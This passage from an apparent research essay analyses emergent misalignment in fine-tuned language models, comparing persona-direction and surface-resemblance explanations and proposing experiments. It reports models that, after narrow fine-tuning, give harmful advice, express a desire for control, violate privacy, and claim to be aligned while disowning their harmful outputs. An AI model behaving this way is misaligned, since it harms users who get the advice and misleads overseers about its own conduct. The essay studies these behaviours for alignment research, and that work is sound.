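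To conclude that surface similarity alone explains emergent misalignment, researchers would need to show that prompts with the same surface features get equally harmful answers whatever their content, and that no internal representation explains the remaining differences. No experiment has done this.

### The argument from control

The opposite argument starts from interventions:

1. Adding a direction to the original model causes misalignment.
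2. Removing it from the fine-tuned model reduces misalignment.
3. Therefore the misalignment caused by fine-tuning runs through this direction.
4. A direction that controls misalignment represents a misaligned persona or intent.
5. Therefore the cause of the transfer is deep.

The evidence for the first two premises is good, at least within the advice datasets. The third follows only for the part of the misalignment that the removal eliminates, and only if removing random directions does much less. In an independent replication on Qwen2.5-14B, removing the direction reduced misalignment from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random one reduced it only to 21.1%, so most of the misalignment in that model depended on the direction. Nadaf's figure of 36% supports a much weaker conclusion.

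The fourth premise is less secure. Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, including sarcasm, understatement, scathing reviews, fiction and first-person narrative as well as the toxic persona. These additional features are closer to kinds of writing than to intentions. A model steered towards satire may recommend robbing a bank because satirical advice reads that way. Wang and colleagues reasonably interpret several of the features as sarcastic personas, but steering alone cannot show whether a feature represents a character or a genre.

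The replication also included a negative control. A model trained on *correct* medical advice gave misaligned answers about as rarely as the original model, yet its activations had moved 61% of the way along the misalignment direction. Most of that movement therefore came from training on medical questions and answers. The replication computed this direction by comparing a misaligned model with the original model, so it would pick up any effect of fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues instead compared aligned and misaligned answers, which should be less vulnerable to this problem, but their method should be tested with the same control.

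Even if the first four steps were sound, the fifth would not follow. A direction can lie between a surface cue and the harmful answer:

$$\text{code template}\;\rightarrow\;\text{persona direction}\;\rightarrow\;\text{harmful answer}$$

Here the direction is a mediator. Removing it prevents the harmful answer, and adding it causes one even without the template. In ordinary use, however, whether the model gives a harmful answer depends on the template. The transfer therefore depends on both an internal representation and a surface feature, so evidence for one explanation is not necessarily evidence against the other. To support the fifth step, researchers would need to show that the direction responds to harmful content when the format stays the same, and stays inactive when the format changes but the content is harmless.

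### Predictions and experiments

The three positions overlap enough that many experiments would not distinguish them. The table lists predictions on which they should differ, though their supporters would need to agree on the details in advance.

| Experiment | General persona | Resemblance | Personas tied to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmless examples in the same format as the harmful ones | Misalignment falls by a similar amount in every format | Prompts near the harmful examples stay the most harmful | The format stops being a trigger |
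| Remove persona directions found before fine-tuning | Misalignment falls for every dataset and test format | The effect depends on the dataset | Misalignment falls, but the directions are active mainly when the cue is present |
| Compare the kinds of misbehaviour that different datasets cause | They are much the same | They follow the training data | They are much the same once each model sees its cue |

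For the first experiment, a team could train one model on a mix of ordinary conversation, insecure code for requests about files, and secure code for requests about mathematics. A second model would get more conversation in place of the secure code. Both would then answer everyday questions formatted as code templates that don't mention files. If models learn which cues predict harm, the template should trigger misalignment only in the second model, and mentioning files should trigger it in the first as well. If distance from the harmful examples matters instead, the template should have a similar effect in both. Supporters of the resemblance account could reply that closeness to the harmless examples should count too, which would make their prediction similar to the context account's. They should therefore choose the distance measure before the experiment.

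The second experiment needs at least three fine-tuned copies of one model: one trained on medical advice, one on the same advice recast as code, and one on insecure code. The researchers would take Nadaf's persona directions from the original model, measure their activity on conversational and code-like questions, and then remove them while each copy answers. They would remove the directions only after training, because a model trained without them might never learn the harmful behaviour. Another copy, trained on secure code, would show whether the directions respond to code itself. The random directions used for comparison should account for as much of the model's activity as the persona directions do, a control that Nadaf's study lacked.

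Existing results bear on the third experiment. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This difference fits an explanation based on resemblance to the training data better than one based on a single persona. But someone who favors the persona explanation can account for almost any such difference by proposing another persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes models that frequently gave harmful answers yet described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful outputs. Someone could say that these models have a deceitful persona, or that they have no consistent persona.

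In a stricter test, researchers would first predict which persona each dataset produces, for example that insecure code produces a saboteur and bad medical advice a reckless adviser. They would then train separate models on conversations with those characters, avoiding code and medicine, and score all the models on Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, which covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. If the persona account is right, the insecure-code model should resemble the saboteur more than the adviser, even on prompts equally distant from its training data. If its behaviour instead depended on how close each prompt was to that data, and resembled neither character, the persona would add nothing to the prediction.
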